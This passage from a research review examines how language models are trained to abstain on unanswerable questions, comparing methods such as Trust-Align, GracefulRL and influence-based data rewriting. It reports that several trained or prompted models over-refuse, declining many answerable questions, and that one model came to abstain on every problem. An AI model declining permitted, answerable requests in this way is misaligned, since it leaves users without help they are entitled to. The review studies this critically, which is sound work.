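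If a help desk received 1,000 questions like these and 2% were unanswerable, Trust-Align 3B would handle about 11 more of the unanswerable questions properly than the original 3B model would. It would also decline about 530 more of the answerable ones, giving about 260 fewer correct answers and about 270 fewer wrong ones. A company doesn't expect this from a model that "knows when to abstain", though whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

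#### The trade-off frontier

A model can always abstain more by becoming more reluctant to answer anything, so Thakur and colleagues draw a trade-off frontier. For each attempt rate on answerable questions, the frontier shows the highest correct abstention rate that any of the other configurations reached while attempting at least that share. Among those that attempted at least 95% of answerable questions, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning had the highest correct abstention rate, at 83.3%.

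Moving along the frontier trades one rate against the other. A model gets better at discrimination, the ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, only if it improves one rate without worsening the other. The three trained models ended up on or near the frontier, and none moved clearly beyond it.

A coin can show how little a high abstention rate proves. Suppose that a model abstains correctly at rate a and attempts answerable questions at rate b, and that a program then replaces a random share r of all its replies with "I don't know". The new rates are

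correct abstention = a + r(1 − a)

attempts = b(1 − r)

Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had a correct abstention rate of 87.7% and an attempt rate of 78.7%. Replacing a random 45% of its replies with abstentions would lower its attempt rate to about Trust-Align 3B's 43.6% and raise its correct abstention rate to about 93%. Adding abstentions at random, without reading the questions, would therefore match or beat the trained model's abstention rate.

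However, the frontier is made up of different models, many much larger, so it can't show whether training improved a particular small model. Applying the same coin flip to the original Qwen 2.5 3B would give only 71% correct abstention at Trust-Align's attempt rate, compared with the 89.3% Trust-Align reached, so Trust-Align's refusals were not random. But beating a coin flip is a low standard, and the original model might have done as well with a stricter instruction.

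Abstain-R1 gives better evidence of transfer. Its prompt alone raised the original model's correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%, which accounts for most of the apparent effect of training. With the same prompt for both models, training added 12 points and reduced attempts to answer by less than three points. Training seems to have made the model better at telling which questions to answer, even on a new subject and with retrieved documents that it had never trained on. Some of the gain may reflect a change of wording, because a model that learned to say "I don't know" instead of "there is no such item" would also score higher.

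Instructions can move a model along the same trade-off without training. RefusalBench's prompt tells models to answer only from the text supplied. Thakur and colleagues tried it on nine configurations with one passage per question. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Some of those refusals of answerable questions may have been justified, because the models were given the passage the question came from less than half of the time.

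### Caution learned on maths problems

Verifiable rewards in maths lowered abstention on other subjects, so a different reward in maths might raise it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, using rewards of 1 for a correct answer, c for abstaining and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the results depended heavily on c. At c = 0.4, a small Qwen 3 model ended up abstaining on every training problem. Once a model abstains almost every time, it rarely produces a correct answer for training to reinforce, so it keeps abstaining.

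Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 50% to 100%, so that term always rewards continuing to try to solve problems, even when success is rare.

We can work out what the formula asks of a model that would solve a problem with probability p if it tried. If it tries a share s of the time, its chance of success is ps and its chance of error is (1 − p)s. The formula is then highest at

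s = (1 − c)/(1 − p), or s = 1 if that is larger than 1

With c = 0.8, the model should always answer when p is at least 80%, answer 40% of the time when p is 50%, and answer 22% of the time when p is 10%. In the last two cases, it makes an error on 20% of attempts, counting abstentions as attempts. The error rate therefore never exceeds 1 − c. In practice, training uses 32 sampled replies, and if none of them is correct, only the second term has any effect and the model learns to abstain.

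Arora and colleagues trained one model with five values of c at once. A sentence at the end of each problem indicated the value, from "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" for c = 0 to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for c = 0.8. A user can then choose how cautious the model is by adding such a sentence.

On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the cautious sentence cut the 4B model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. If the optimistic version never abstained, about 21% of its answers were right, compared with about 67% of the cautious version's. Abstaining at random often enough to remove 89% of the errors would also have removed about 89% of the correct answers. The 4B model therefore abstained selectively, which the Trust-Align models failed to do on DeclineCraft, although it was still working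 on the subject it had trained on.

The method also worked in Minesweeper, where the safe option is to avoid mines without finishing the board. The researchers trained a model on puzzles that take eight moves and tested it on longer ones. At c = 0.5, it solved 77.4% of them and hit a mine in 6.0%, while a model trained only to win solved 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

For transfer to other subjects, they ran the maths-trained model on AbstentionBench. This changes the reason for abstaining as well as the subject, because the model learned to decline problems that were too hard for it and the benchmark asks questions that have no reliable answer. They report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of abstentions that were justified:

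F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

| Model | Mean F1 on AbstentionBench |
|---|---|
| Maths-trained model, c = 0.2 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary chat model | 0.590 |
| Maths-trained model, c = 0.8 | 0.677 |

The sentence clearly still worked outside maths, but the scores don't show whether the model abstained on the right questions. In the maths and science sets that Kirichenko and colleagues made by deleting context, half the questions are unanswerable. A model that abstained on every question in such a set would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is almost the cautious model's score. To rule out indiscriminate abstention, we would need to know what share of the answerable questions the cautious model still attempted.

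It is also unclear how much of the lead over the chat model came from training, since a system prompt alone raised abstention in the earlier tests. The mean combines all six reasons for abstaining, so it could rise without any improvement on false premises. Arora and colleagues claim only "hints of generalization", which seems about right.

### Which training examples shape abstention

If a model's abstention depends on a small part of its training data, developers could change that part instead of adding a separate training stage. To find the examples that matter, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, collected 300 questions on which a model should abstain, mostly because nobody knows the answer or the premise is false. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more.

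For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuning examples were ranked by their estimated effect on abstention, from helpful to harmful. One example near the helpful end asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply declined because she is fictional. Another, near the harmful end, asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the reply compared them confidently.

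The researchers selected 2.5% of the training examples, changed them in different ways, and retrained each model. Counting the selected examples twice or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their replies had much larger effects. The model abstained more on unanswerable questions when the new replies were abstentions and less when they were answers. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

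The finding matters for invented terms because ordinary fine-tuning data probably contains many confident replies about obscure names, and adding a few thousand refusals may do little if those replies remain. But the main results cover questions that nobody can answer, and they measure recall, which also rises when a model declines too much. The paper does report that the changes mostly affected relevant behaviour and did not damage the models' other abilities.

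### The combination nobody tested

None of these five studies trains a model on one kind of unanswerable question and then tests it on invented entities inside a retrieval system. AbstentionBench includes Alcuna's questions about invented entities, but its models answer without searching. The maths-trained model took the same test, also without searching. Zhou and colleagues supply documents, but their questions are about real people and events.

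DeclineCraft comes closest, since it tested Abstain-R1 on unfamiliar names and retrieved pages at once, but those names all belong to real items. The program that generated the questions accidentally invented a few items, including one made of "steel", a material the game doesn't have. Thakur and colleagues removed these questions by hand as malformed, along with other faulty ones, for a total of 21.

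The models frequently deny real items, which shows that they don't reliably report only what they find. An assistant that did so would treat real and invented names alike. The form of a name could also matter. "Copper horse armour" follows the pattern of four other items in the documents, which may lead a model to guess a value, while a blend such as "Airsicol" has no similar items there. A trained model's results on one kind of name therefore can't substitute for its results on the other.
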